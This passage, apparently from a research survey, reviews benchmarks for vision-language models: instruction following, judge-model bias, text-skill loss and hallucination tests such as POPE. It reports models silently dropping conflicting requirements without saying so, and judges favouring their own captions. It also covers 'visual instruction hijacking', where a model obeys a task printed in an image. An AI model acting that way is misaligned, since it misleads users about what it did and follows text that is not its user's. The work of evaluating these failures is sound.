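| Mapping | New names for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|
| Natural | 1, 2, 3, 4, or I, II, III, IV, or first, second, third, fourth |
| Neutral | Smith, Johnson, Williams, Jones, or foo, dog, hip, oh |
| Unnatural | D, A, B, C |

Accuracy would be a poor score here, since a model that can't answer the questions would fail however well it obeyed. Shi and colleagues instead compare the model's new answers with its own original ones. Let $a_i$ be the original answer to question $i$, $v(a_i)$ the new name for that answer, and $b_i$ what the model gives after the instruction. The Match Ratio is

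$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[b_i = v(a_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model originally answered four questions with A, B, C and D. Under the unnatural mapping, it should write D, A, B and C. If it writes D, A, C and C, three of the four match and its Match Ratio is 0.75. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so the score would be the same if all four original answers had been wrong.

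The Match Ratio assumes that the model would choose the same option again. A model that is unsure whether to answer B or C may switch when the prompt changes, and it then loses a match even if it applied the new names perfectly. Shi and colleagues found signs of this. After remapping, a model mostly kept its answers to questions it had first answered correctly. Most changes were on questions it had first answered incorrectly, which they took to be the ones the model was unsure about. Rewording the questions without renaming anything would show how much of the mismatch comes from this uncertainty, but the Match Ratio does not correct for it.

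In the 2023 results, even the best model, InstructBLIP, had an average Match Ratio of only 44.47%, followed by LLaVA at 43.79%. Models scored above chance on the natural and neutral mappings, but most results for the unnatural mapping were well below chance. Guessing among four options would give a Match Ratio of 25%, while a model that ignores the instruction and repeats its original letters would score zero. The scores below chance therefore suggest that the models often kept the familiar letters.

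Kosmos-2 came last, with 16.41%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to guessing. But guesses should match a model's earlier answers about as often as they match the correct ones. On ScienceQA that would be roughly 36% of the time, and Kosmos-2 reached only 17.70%, so it must have had a more systematic problem.

### Does learning to see make models less obedient?

Most vision-language models start from a language model that already follows instructions. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, used label remapping to test whether that ability survives training on images. They built versions of LLaVA around two Llama models and trained them on different datasets. One had 5,000 questions about photographs with an instruction about the form of the answer, and another had the same photographs and questions without the instruction.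 Two more replaced the photographs with captions.

With Llama 2 as the base, every trained version followed instructions less well than the original language model, except one trained on captions with format instructions. Training on captions without such instructions also lowered the score, so images can't be the only cause. Versions that saw format instructions in training generally did better than those that didn't, which suggests an easy remedy. Further tuning, which can also weaken in-context learning, evidently needs to include examples of instruction following to preserve that ability.

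The remapping questions in this study were text only, and the score gave partial credit for overlapping words. For example, "The movie review is positive" scored 0.4 when the expected answer was "positive". Some of the decline may therefore come from wordier replies rather than a failure to apply the mapping, although a wordy reply also fails to follow an instruction to answer in one word.

### Constraints that a program can check

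Label remapping tests a single odd instruction. Ordinary requests include other kinds of instruction, such as "use at most 100 words" or "reply in valid JSON" (a structured data format that software can read). IFEval, a text-only test from 2023, uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, for example by counting words or looking for a required phrase. The result therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply.

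By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They wrote 58 new constraints and added them to 300 unpublished user prompts to make IFBench. One requires two statements for every question in the reply, and another forbids repeating any word. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

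IFBench reports a strict and a loose score. For the loose score, it also checks the reply with the first or last line and some formatting removed, so that an opening like "Sure, here is your summary" does not cause a reply that otherwise follows the instructions to fail.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. The low scores alone don't show this, because the researchers deliberately chose hard constraints, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of sentence types, which is harder than writing in lower case. Their training experiments are better evidence. They rewarded models for passing the checks and varied what the models practised on. Adding more of IFEval's own constraints to the training helped on IFEval but made little difference on IFBench. Models trained on different values from those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when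 the test used 1 to 20, also did worse than models trained on the same values.

Training on a wide range of constraints helped with new ones. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models would write a usable recipe that breaks the rule. Models trained on the checks tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe, which a checking program would still score higher.

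### Adding images

*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to images with MM-IFEval, which has 400 items. In 300 of them, the model writes about a picture while following an average of 5.1 constraints. These come from 32 types, which cover length, numbers, language and format, rhetoric, roles and keywords. The other 100 items depend on details of the picture, such as which letters on a poster remain visible when its right half is covered.

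No program can check all of these, so Ding and colleagues use three methods. A program checks rules such as a limit of 20 to 30 words. For a rule such as "don't mention any colour", a second model judges whether the reply complies. For "write in a sad tone", the tested model writes one reply with the constraint and one without, and the judge compares them. This comparison is sensible because a description of a funeral may sound sad even without the constraint. GPT-4o had the best score when the benchmark was released, 64.6%.

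But many of MM-IFEval's constraints concern only the text. In *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) removed the image and found that a reply could still pass while describing an invented scene. Their test, VC-IFEval, uses constraints that refer to the picture, such as describing only what the pedestrians are doing. GPT-4o judges whether the reply obeys them and whether the model obeys them better with the image than without it. The final score averages the two results. This makes it harder to pass without using the image, but every judgement now depends on another model.

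MM-IFEval-Pro uses programs to check every constraint. It has 1,279 items in Chinese and English, with 52 types of constraint in eight categories. The programs count words in English and characters in Chinese. Xiao and colleagues kept an ordinary item only if a vision-language model had produced a reply that passed every check. This removes impossible requests, but it also removes hard ones that the model happened to fail, so the scores are probably too high for models of similar ability.

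Qwen3-VL-8B met 78.73% of the constraints on average, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 74.5% and InternVL3.5-8B 64.64%. Training on similar constraints raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by almost 23 points, to 87.55%, but its MM-IFEval score by only 3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B gained about 11 points on the same test and 3 on MM-IFEval. The training does transfer to other tests, as Xiao and colleagues argue, but both models improved much more on the kinds of constraints they were trained on, as also happened with IFEval.

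### Many constraints at once, on video

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten models on 306 instructions about short videos. It covers 40 types of constraint, of which 19 concern format, 11 content, five style and five the structure of the reply. Programs check seven types directly, such as whether the output is valid JSON. For another 11, such as word limits, a judge model first extracts the required number or phrase from the instruction, and a program then checks the reply against it. A judge model alone checks the remaining 22, which include tone, chronological order and whether the reply mentions the right things in the video.

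Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if a model meets constraint $j$ of instruction $i$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ instructions and $M$ constraints in total, the two main scores are

$$\text{constraint pass rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{instruction pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} c_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if the model meets every constraint in the instruction. Gemini 3 Pro met 86.59% of the constraints, but it met every constraint in only 52.94% of the instructions. This gap is about what one would expect, because most instructions have four to seven constraints, and a model with an independent 86.59% chance of meeting each of five would meet them all 49% of the time. In about three quarters of the instructions it failed, Gemini broke exactly one constraint.

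Xu and colleagues also argue that constraints interfere with each other. Across the ten models, compliance with limits on the number of sentences fell from 90% in instructions with at most three constraints to 70% in those with at least six, perhaps because the models needed more sentences to fit everything in. But compliance with requests to leave something out rose from 35% to 53%. The instructions with more constraints also differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of adding a constraint.

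*Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,500 instructions about videos of up to ten minutes. It multiplies the score for each instruction by 1 if the reply addresses the task and by 0 if it does not, so a perfectly formatted reply to the wrong question scores 0. The table compares both tests.

| Model | VCIFBench, constraints met (%) | VCIFBench, whole instructions (%) | Video-IFBench, constraints met (%) | Video-IFBench, whole instructions (%) |
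|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.6 | 52.9 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.7 | 51.6 | 72.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9 | 27.1 | 48.0 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.4 | 5.6 | 43.1 | 16.0 |

GPT-5.4 matched Gemini 3 Pro on VCIFBench but fell far behind on Video-IFBench. Much of the difference comes from conditional instructions, which both tests include. In one VCIFBench example, the model is shown a plant and must give one kind of description if it is reviving and another if it is wilting. GPT-5.4 fully satisfied 7.6% of Video-IFBench's most complex conditional instructions, in which one condition leads to another, while Gemini 3 Pro fully satisfied 46.0%.

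A model that misreads the video will choose the wrong branch even if it can follow the instruction, so these items test video understanding as well as instruction following. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini one frame per second but GPT-5.4 only 50 frames per video, or one every 12 seconds for a ten-minute video, whereas in VCIFBench both models got one frame every two seconds. With so few frames, GPT-5.4 may have missed the events that decided the branch, although it also scored lower than Gemini on instructions without conditions (34.7% against 52.3% on those with a single task).

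The judges also add some uncertainty. In a check of 630 decisions, the judge for VCIFBench agreed with the majority vote of three people 88.89% of the time. One wrong decision can fail a whole instruction, so these mistakes affect instruction pass rates more than constraint pass rates.

Results for the same model on the same test can also differ widely. Xiao and colleagues report 58.68% for Qwen3-VL-8B on MM-IFEval, while Xu and colleagues report 68.15%. The difference comes entirely from the 300 writing items, where the scores were 61.28% and 75.20%. On the other 100 items, Xiao and colleagues report the higher score, 51% compared with 47%. Some of the writing items need a judge, and the two groups may have used different ones. They may also have used different settings for generating the replies. The nine-point gap is larger than most improvements that researchers report from training.

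### When the request and the picture conflict

The tests so far assume that a model can do what the user asks, but it can't when the request contradicts itself or what the image or video shows. For example, if a user asks for a caption about the three cooks in a video that shows two, the model would have to invent a cook to comply.

Xu and colleagues wrote Conflict-100, a set of 100 impossible instructions, each for a different video. Each requirement is reasonable by itself, but two or three of them can't all be met together, and nothing in the prompt indicates the conflict. For example, one instruction requires the reply to mention the visible ingredients but also requires every noun phrase to refer to a person or a utensil. Other conflicts involve the visual evidence more directly. Some instructions require a slightly wrong attribute or count for something in the video, and others require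 an exact hidden cause while limiting the reply to visible facts.

Only 60 of 1,000 replies from ten models pointed out that the requirements conflicted. For wrong details such as attributes, counts or positions, 3 out of 100 did. To rule out simple failures of vision or language, Xu and colleagues read 152 replies that were well written and faithful to the video. In 60.5% of them, the model had met a convenient part of the request and dropped the rest without saying so. When a requirement to include something conflicted with a ban, and the preference was clear, the models followed the requirement in 23 of 25 cases.

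Failing to mention a conflict is worse in some cases than in others. If someone asks for a full list of steps in ten words, a slightly longer list may be the most useful reply, and many people would give one without comment. Saying nothing is worse when the request contains a false claim about the picture, because a reply that follows the request then repeats the claim as fact. A checker that only looked for the phrase "three cooks" would reward that reply. Pointing out the mistake should count as success in these cases, so a test has to mark them separately, as Conflict-100 does.

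### Whose instructions count?

Pictures can contain instructions too. A photograph of a worksheet may include "Translate the following sentence", and a screenshot may show a message to someone else. The model receives the printed words and the user's words in one sequence and must identify which words are requests to it.

MM-IFEval-Pro includes a set of items that test what Xiao and colleagues call visual instruction hijacking. The image shows only a printed task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, and the user asks the model to read out the text in the image. The model should copy out the printed task, but Qwen3-VL-8B classified the review instead and replied "Negative".

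A program compares the reply with the printed text using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The reply passes if this distance, adjusted for length, is below 0.1. This rule is easy to apply, but it could fail a model that begins with "The text in the image reads:" and then copies a short task perfectly, even though the model has not been hijacked.

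Xiao and colleagues report scores for the whole test with and without these items:

| Model | Without hijacking items (%) | With hijacking items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.21 | 78.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.60 | 74.50 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 73.40 | 76.80 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 71.40 | 64.70 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.50 | 64.64 |

The second column mixes the hijacking items with all the others, so the small differences understate how often the models failed the hijacking items. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score hardly changed, which Xiao and colleagues describe as relatively stable. It therefore did about as well on the hijacking items as on the rest, and failed roughly a quarter of them. The hijacking items use plain printed sentences with no attempt to deceive, unlike text that an attacker hides in an image.

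Whether a model follows instructions printed in an image should depend on the user's request. Someone who photographs a worksheet and writes "do exercise 3" wants the model to carry out the printed instruction, while someone who asks for a transcription only wants it copied. Ignoring all text in images would therefore not solve the problem. Since every hijacking item asks for a transcription, a model could pass them all by copying whatever text it sees. Testing each image with both requests, one to copy the printed task and one to do it, would show whether the model can tell them apart.

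## Language ability: the quality of what a model writes

Researchers use "language ability" for three things. The first is whether a model writes clear, relevant text about an image. The second is how accurate, complete and well written its descriptions of images are. The third is how well it handles tasks without images, because training on images can weaken the skills of the language model it was built from. A model can write fluently about a photograph it has misread, or describe photographs well but be worse at arithmetic than the original language model.

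### ChEF's language score

ChEF's score covers the first of these. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 score the reasoning that a model writes before answering a multiple-choice question, on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 received the question, the correct answer, the model's reasoning and its final choice, but not the image. They told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The test used 250 questions.

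The researchers chose GPT-4 because earlier studies found that its scores agreed with human judgements better than older automatic measures did. They gave it the right answer to check the reasoning against. They also told it to assume that everything the tested model said about the image was true, because otherwise it might have penalised a correct description of something the question didn't mention.

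GPT-4 scored only the reasoning behind correct answers. When Shi and colleagues included wrong answers, these accounted for most of the scores between 0 and 3, so the lowest scores mainly reflected accuracy. GPT-4 also scored each reply on its own, which takes nine evaluations per question for nine models, instead of the 36 needed to compare every pair of replies.

Finally, GPT-4 had to explain its assessment before giving a score, so that the score could depend on the explanation. GPT-4 did this five times for each reply, and the software averaged the scores to reduce random variation.

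The scores ranged from 45.86 for Kosmos-2 to 90.85 for LLaMA-Adapter-v2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Shikra had the second-lowest score, 66.67, although it was the second most accurate of the nine models on MMBench. Shi and colleagues explain that Kosmos-2 and Shikra tended to answer directly, with little or no reasoning. A short answer can be readable, so these scores partly measure whether a model followed the instruction to think step by step.

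Because only correct answers were scored, GPT-4 also judged each model on a different set of questions. Kosmos-2 scored near chance on ScienceQA, so many of its correct answers there were probably lucky guesses, which are unlikely to rest on good reasoning.

### A false description can score well

The instruction to believe the model's visual claims causes a more serious problem. Suppose a photograph shows an empty road in the rain. The model correctly answers that the weather is wet, but also writes that a cyclist in a red helmet is waiting there. Because GPT-4 has to accept the cyclist, the invention doesn't lower the model's score and may even raise it by adding detail.

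One of the study's examples may show this. The question asks which animal's feet are "also" adapted for digging, and the options are a groundhog and a bottlenose dolphin. Shikra wrote that the picture showed two small black and white animals on sand, and concluded that the answer was a badger. Shikra was still marked correct because it chose the groundhog when the software compared the option letters. LLaVA wrote that the picture showed two groundhogs, one with its feet in the air, and that this indicated feet suited to digging.

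Groundhogs are mostly brown, so at least one of these descriptions is probably wrong. The word "also" suggests that the picture showed some other digging animal. GPT-4 gave Shikra a score of 6 and LLaVA a 9. It praised LLaVA's inference from the position of the feet, but that inference would be weak even if the description were right.

### How well do judges agree with people?

Older measures such as CIDEr compare a description's wording with human captions. They can miss serious errors because a wrong caption may share most of its words with a right one. Xu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multi-Grained Concept Annotations for Multimodal Large Language Models*, give an example in which one of their models wrote "sitting" instead of "laying", and "on the floor next to a toilet" instead of "on top of a toilet".

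A judge model that sees the image could in principle catch such mistakes. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, measured how well judges' scores for captions matched human ratings. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of captions and counts the pairs that the judge and the people rank in the same order ($C$) and in the opposite order ($D$). Leaving ties aside,

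$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

GPT-4o's caption scores correlated with human ratings at a Kendall's tau of 0.561 on Nebula, a set of about 33,000 rated captions, and 0.615 on the smaller Flickr8k-Expert. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.561 means GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs. This makes GPT-4o useful for comparing models over thousands of captions, but much less useful for deciding which of two captions is better.

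### Do judges use the image?

A model judging answers about an image may not use the image, even when it is provided. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question about a picture, then compared the choices with human preferences. On their main test, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 66.92% of the time with the image and 64.94% without it.

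Zou and colleagues blame a preference for informative answers, meaning those that add facts, explanations or examples. In one case, the question is what a park is called, but the picture doesn't show the name. One answer avoids naming the park, and the other gives a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although when the same model answered the question itself, it recognised that the picture didn't show the name.

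The researchers measured this preference by comparing each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o was 59.0 percentage points more accurate on the first group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 40.6 points more accurate. GPT-4o's overall accuracy looked respectable because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. When the researchers balanced the two groups, judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

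These differences probably overstate the bias. Zou and colleagues assign people a bias of zero only because they compare the human choices with themselves. A second group of people would also disagree with the first on some pairs, probably more often where the first group had gone against the usual preference. In an extreme case, if everyone chose at random and picked the more informative answer 68% of the time, the second group would show a bias of 36 points. The small effect of removing the image is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

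Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested newer judges by altering their inputs. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers blacked out the picture, replaced it with an unrelated one, or blacked it out and deleted the question. A good judge should lower its score sharply in all three cases. The table shows the average drop as a share of the largest drop possible from the first score, so a fall from 9 to 7 counts as 2/8, or 0.25.

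| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image, no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.099 | 0.289 | 0.215 |

GPT-5.1 gave similar scores even when it had neither the image nor the question. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, so the choice of judge matters a lot. Lee and colleagues also tested whether judges kept their scores high only because they had to give a number, but letting three judges decline to score changed the overall results little. Telling the judges to inspect the question, the image and the answer separately helped somewhat, raising the overall reliability of Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning version from 0.660 to 0.726.

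### Length, position and self-preference

Longer answers are usually more informative, so a preference for length is hard to separate from a preference for information. When Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, which suggests length explains only part of it. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a more direct test, which pairs a bare correct answer with a long, well-structured argument for a wrong one. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), a study of answers about charts, the most accurate judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, also had the strongest preference for longer answers.

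The order of the answers can also affect a judge's decision. *Flex-Judge* (2025) reports that its judges of multimodal answers chose the first answer more often than people did. Randomising the order stops this bias from systematically favouring one model, though individual decisions still depend on the order. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals which decisions change.

Results in English may not hold for other languages. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models that judge text in several languages and found that they favoured the first answer in every language. When people considered two answers equally good but the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 79.4% of the time in Spanish and 53.6% in Yoruba. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that such models judged the same material inconsistently across languages and did worst in languages with little training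 data.

Judges may also prefer their own writing. This is difficult to measure, because a model that rates its own captions highly may simply write good captions. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models each write captions for 4,500 photographs, then had every model score all 54,000 captions. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to the captions of model $i$. The researchers standardised these scores twice:

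$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\text{sd}_i(\Phi_{ij})}, \qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\text{sd}_j(z_{ij})}$$

The first step removes differences in how generous the judges are, and the second removes differences in caption quality that the judges agree on. The remaining value for $i = j$ measures the model's preference for its own captions, and it was positive for all 12 models. When the judges also saw captions written by people, it ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, which is close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. These values compare a model with the other judges, so even a high value may correspond to a small difference in the original scores.

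A model may overrate its own caption because it repeats a mistake, not because it favors its own writing. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored this caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have misread the photograph the same way when writing the caption and when judging it, in which case asking it to be impartial would not help.

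Combining different judges is a better remedy. A weighted panel of five models, including GPT-4o, cut the average self-preference to 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The panel agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on Nebula (0.564 for the panel) but less on Flickr8k-Expert (0.590). Running five models also costs more than running one.

### What happens to text-only skills?

In 2024, several studies found that training on images could damage a language model's other abilities. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared three LLaVA models with the language models they were built on, using eight text-only tests. The version based on Mistral did worse than Mistral on seven of them. The two based on Vicuna, a weaker language model than Mistral, matched or beat Vicuna on most.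 All three got worse at GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and better at CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

The researchers suggest that the models learned some of this knowledge from pictures. For each model, they examined 20 questions that only the version trained on images had answered correctly, and judged that a picture could convey the knowledge needed for 60% of them. One example was where cars usually travel at very high speeds. But they didn't report how common such questions are in the whole test, so 60% may be typical of it.

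More recent models still show losses. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares the language model extracted from each of six released vision-language models with a text-only counterpart. The table shows the change on IFEval, a text-only test of instruction following.

| Vision-language model | Text-only counterpart | Change on IFEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
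| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 |

The models largely kept their factual knowledge. They lost the most on tests that require an exact form of output. Failures included essays that ended too early and a required phrase, "My answer is maybe", cut to "My answer". Qwen2.5-VL also lost 14.3 points on GSM8K, but worse mathematics may not explain all of that loss, because the scoring software has to find the final answer in the model's reasoning.

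Further training of any kind might have caused such damage, so Choi and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further on text alone. It scored the same as the original on IFEval and 5.5 points higher on GSM8K. Training on images is therefore a likely cause, though the released models also differ from their counterparts in other ways.

The researchers trace the damage to the attention sink, a token near the start of the text that receives a large share of the model's attention. They argue that a strong sink keeps attention to the other tokens stable, and that training on images can weaken it. Sink strength in the text-only models predicted the order of the IFEval losses with a rank correlation of 0.97. Six models are too few to establish the relationship, but the correlation was still 0.88 in a larger set of 17.

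Tests in English may understate the loss. In *MammothModa* (2024), She, Pan and colleagues found that training on images lowered their model's score by 2.8 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in English, but by 7.6 and 6.0 points on two Chinese equivalents. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, found that adding text-only examples to the training reduced the loss on Basque trivia questions but did not eliminate it. The researchers suspect that they used too few of these examples, which made up 17% of the training data.

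Other remedies have had mixed results. She et al. gave the model separate attention weights for visual tokens, which removed most of the loss in both languages. Ratzlaff et al. mixed a small proportion of Mistral's original weights back into the LLaVA version and recovered most of its text-only performance. Choi et al. tried several ways of merging weights on a newer model, but none restored the lost skills.

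### Training on images and text from the start

Another approach is to train a new model on images and text together instead of adding images to a finished language model. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion visual tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text-only tests was about the same with or without the images, but the models trained on images did better at spatial reasoning in text.

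When computing power is limited, adding images still makes a model worse at predicting text. Wu and colleagues estimate that a model with one visual token for every ten text tokens needs 4.7% more computation to predict text as well as a text-only model. With three visual tokens for every ten, it needs 16.9% more.

*More Than Seeing* (2026) also found little overall effect when it compared matched training runs with and without the content of the images. Average scores on 15 text-only tests were nearly the same, though the models trained with the image content did somewhat better at coding and commonsense reasoning.

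Joint training therefore seems to avoid a general loss of text skills. But these tests mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and Wu and colleagues tested their models before any instruction tuning. Adapted models lost the most on tests of following exact instructions, and neither study shows whether joint training prevents those losses.

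## Visual hallucination: describing what is not in the image

A visual hallucination occurs when a model makes a claim about an image that the image does not support. For example, a model hallucinates if it is shown a photograph of an empty car outside a shop and writes that a woman is sitting at the wheel.

Other mistakes about the same photograph have different causes. If the number plate is blurred and the model reads an 8 as a 3, it has misread a detail that is in the image. If it names the make of the car correctly but gives the wrong launch year, it has made a factual error that no photograph of the car would correct. If it reads a two-hour limit on the parking sign and 1 pm on the shop's clock, then gives 4 pm as the latest the driver can stay, it has made a reasoning error.

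Hallucination and misreading are the hardest errors to tell apart, because both can produce the same wrong sentence. A tester can sometimes distinguish them by changing the picture. For example, a sharper photograph should correct a misread number plate but wouldn't remove an invented driver. Most tests skip this step and count both mistakes as hallucinations.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, list three kinds of hallucination. A model may mention an object that isn't there, give a real object the wrong attribute, such as its colour, or get the relation between two objects wrong. Some tests add wrong counts as a fourth kind. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, show two of these kinds in a model's caption for a painting of a brown dog dressed like the Mona Lisa. The model added two more dogs and two people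 in the background. The people are invented objects, and the extra dogs make the count wrong.

### Counting invented objects in a caption

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures object hallucination in free descriptions. It uses photographs from COCO, whose labels record which of 80 kinds of object appear in each one. Software finds the words in a caption that name one of these kinds, treating "man" as "person", for example, and looks for each kind among the photograph's known objects. It then computes two scores:

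$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a man, a dog and a frisbee, and the model writes "A man throws a frisbee to a brown dog beside a bench." The caption mentions four objects and the bench is not in the photograph, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/4 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. If the model's caption for a second photograph mentions two objects, both present, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ over the two captions is 1/6 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2.

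CHAIR only checks for objects, so it would not detect a mistake about the dog's colour. In the mistake about the painting, it would count the two people as errors but not the extra dogs, because the picture contains a dog.

Longer captions also tend to score worse on $\text{CHAIR}_s$. If each mention of an object has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption that mentions four objects has a 19% chance of containing a hallucination, and one that mentions twelve has a 46% chance. A model that wrote only "A dog" for pictures of dogs would get a perfect score. CHAIR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the captions are and what share of the visible objects they mention.

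### Asking about one object at a time

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from 2023, avoids the difficulty of searching captions by asking questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, describe its most common version, which uses 500 COCO photographs and six questions about each. Three questions concern objects that the labels list as present, and three concern objects that they don't list. POPE has three variants, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

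- The random variant picks them at random.
- The popular variant picks the absent objects that are most common in the dataset as a whole.
- The adversarial variant picks the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph, such as a knife when the picture shows a fork.

Absent objects are harder to rule out when they usually appear alongside something in the image, because training biases the model towards answering that they are there. InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" for 4% of the random absent objects, 15% of the popular ones and 24% of the adversarial ones. Some of the labels are wrong, which probably inflates the last figure a little.

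POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the present objects that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each variant has 1,500 questions whose answer is "yes" and 1,500 whose answer is "no". A model that always says "yes" gets half of them right, so its accuracy and precision are both 50%. Its recall is 100%, because it never misses an object, and its F1 is

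$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 66.7\%$$

A model that answers "yes" to every POPE question gets an F1 of 66.7%, which might look like modest ability even though its answers don't depend on the image. For ChEF, Shi and colleagues used POPE's questions with likelihood scoring and took accuracy as the hallucination score, which at least makes a constant answer easy to spot, because it scores 50%.

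One real model, Qwen2-VL-7B, came close to the opposite failure of always saying "no". Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *ESC* that it had an accuracy of 50.8% on POPE and an F1 of only 3.4%. With 3,000 questions, these figures imply that it said "yes" fewer than 30 times and was nearly always right when it did. It almost never said that an absent object was present, so it would look excellent if only hallucinations were counted. Its accuracy rose to about 80% when a second model checked its answers and could ask it to try again. This suggests that Qwen2-VL-7B could recognise many of the objects and that something about the original set-up led it to say "no", although the second model also chose the final answers.

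### Correcting POPE's labels

Neuhaus and Hein examined how far errors in COCO's labels affected POPE. Two people rechecked all 500 photographs and agreed on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Among the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the original labellers had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli.

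The "no" answers were better, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of the errors involved objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Only 0.3% of the answers about random absent objects were wrong, compared with 2.6% for popular ones and 2.2% for adversarial ones. This makes sense because an object that often appears in similar scenes is more likely to be present but unnoticed.

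RePOPE corrects POPE's wrong labels and removes its ambiguous questions. These changes altered the ranking of the 17 open models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. The table shows six of them, with results averaged over the three variants. The last two columns give the share of questions about absent objects that each model answered "yes", calculated from the published counts.

| Model | POPE F1 (rank) | RePOPE F1 (rank) | Absent objects affirmed, POPE (%) | Absent objects affirmed, RePOPE (%) |
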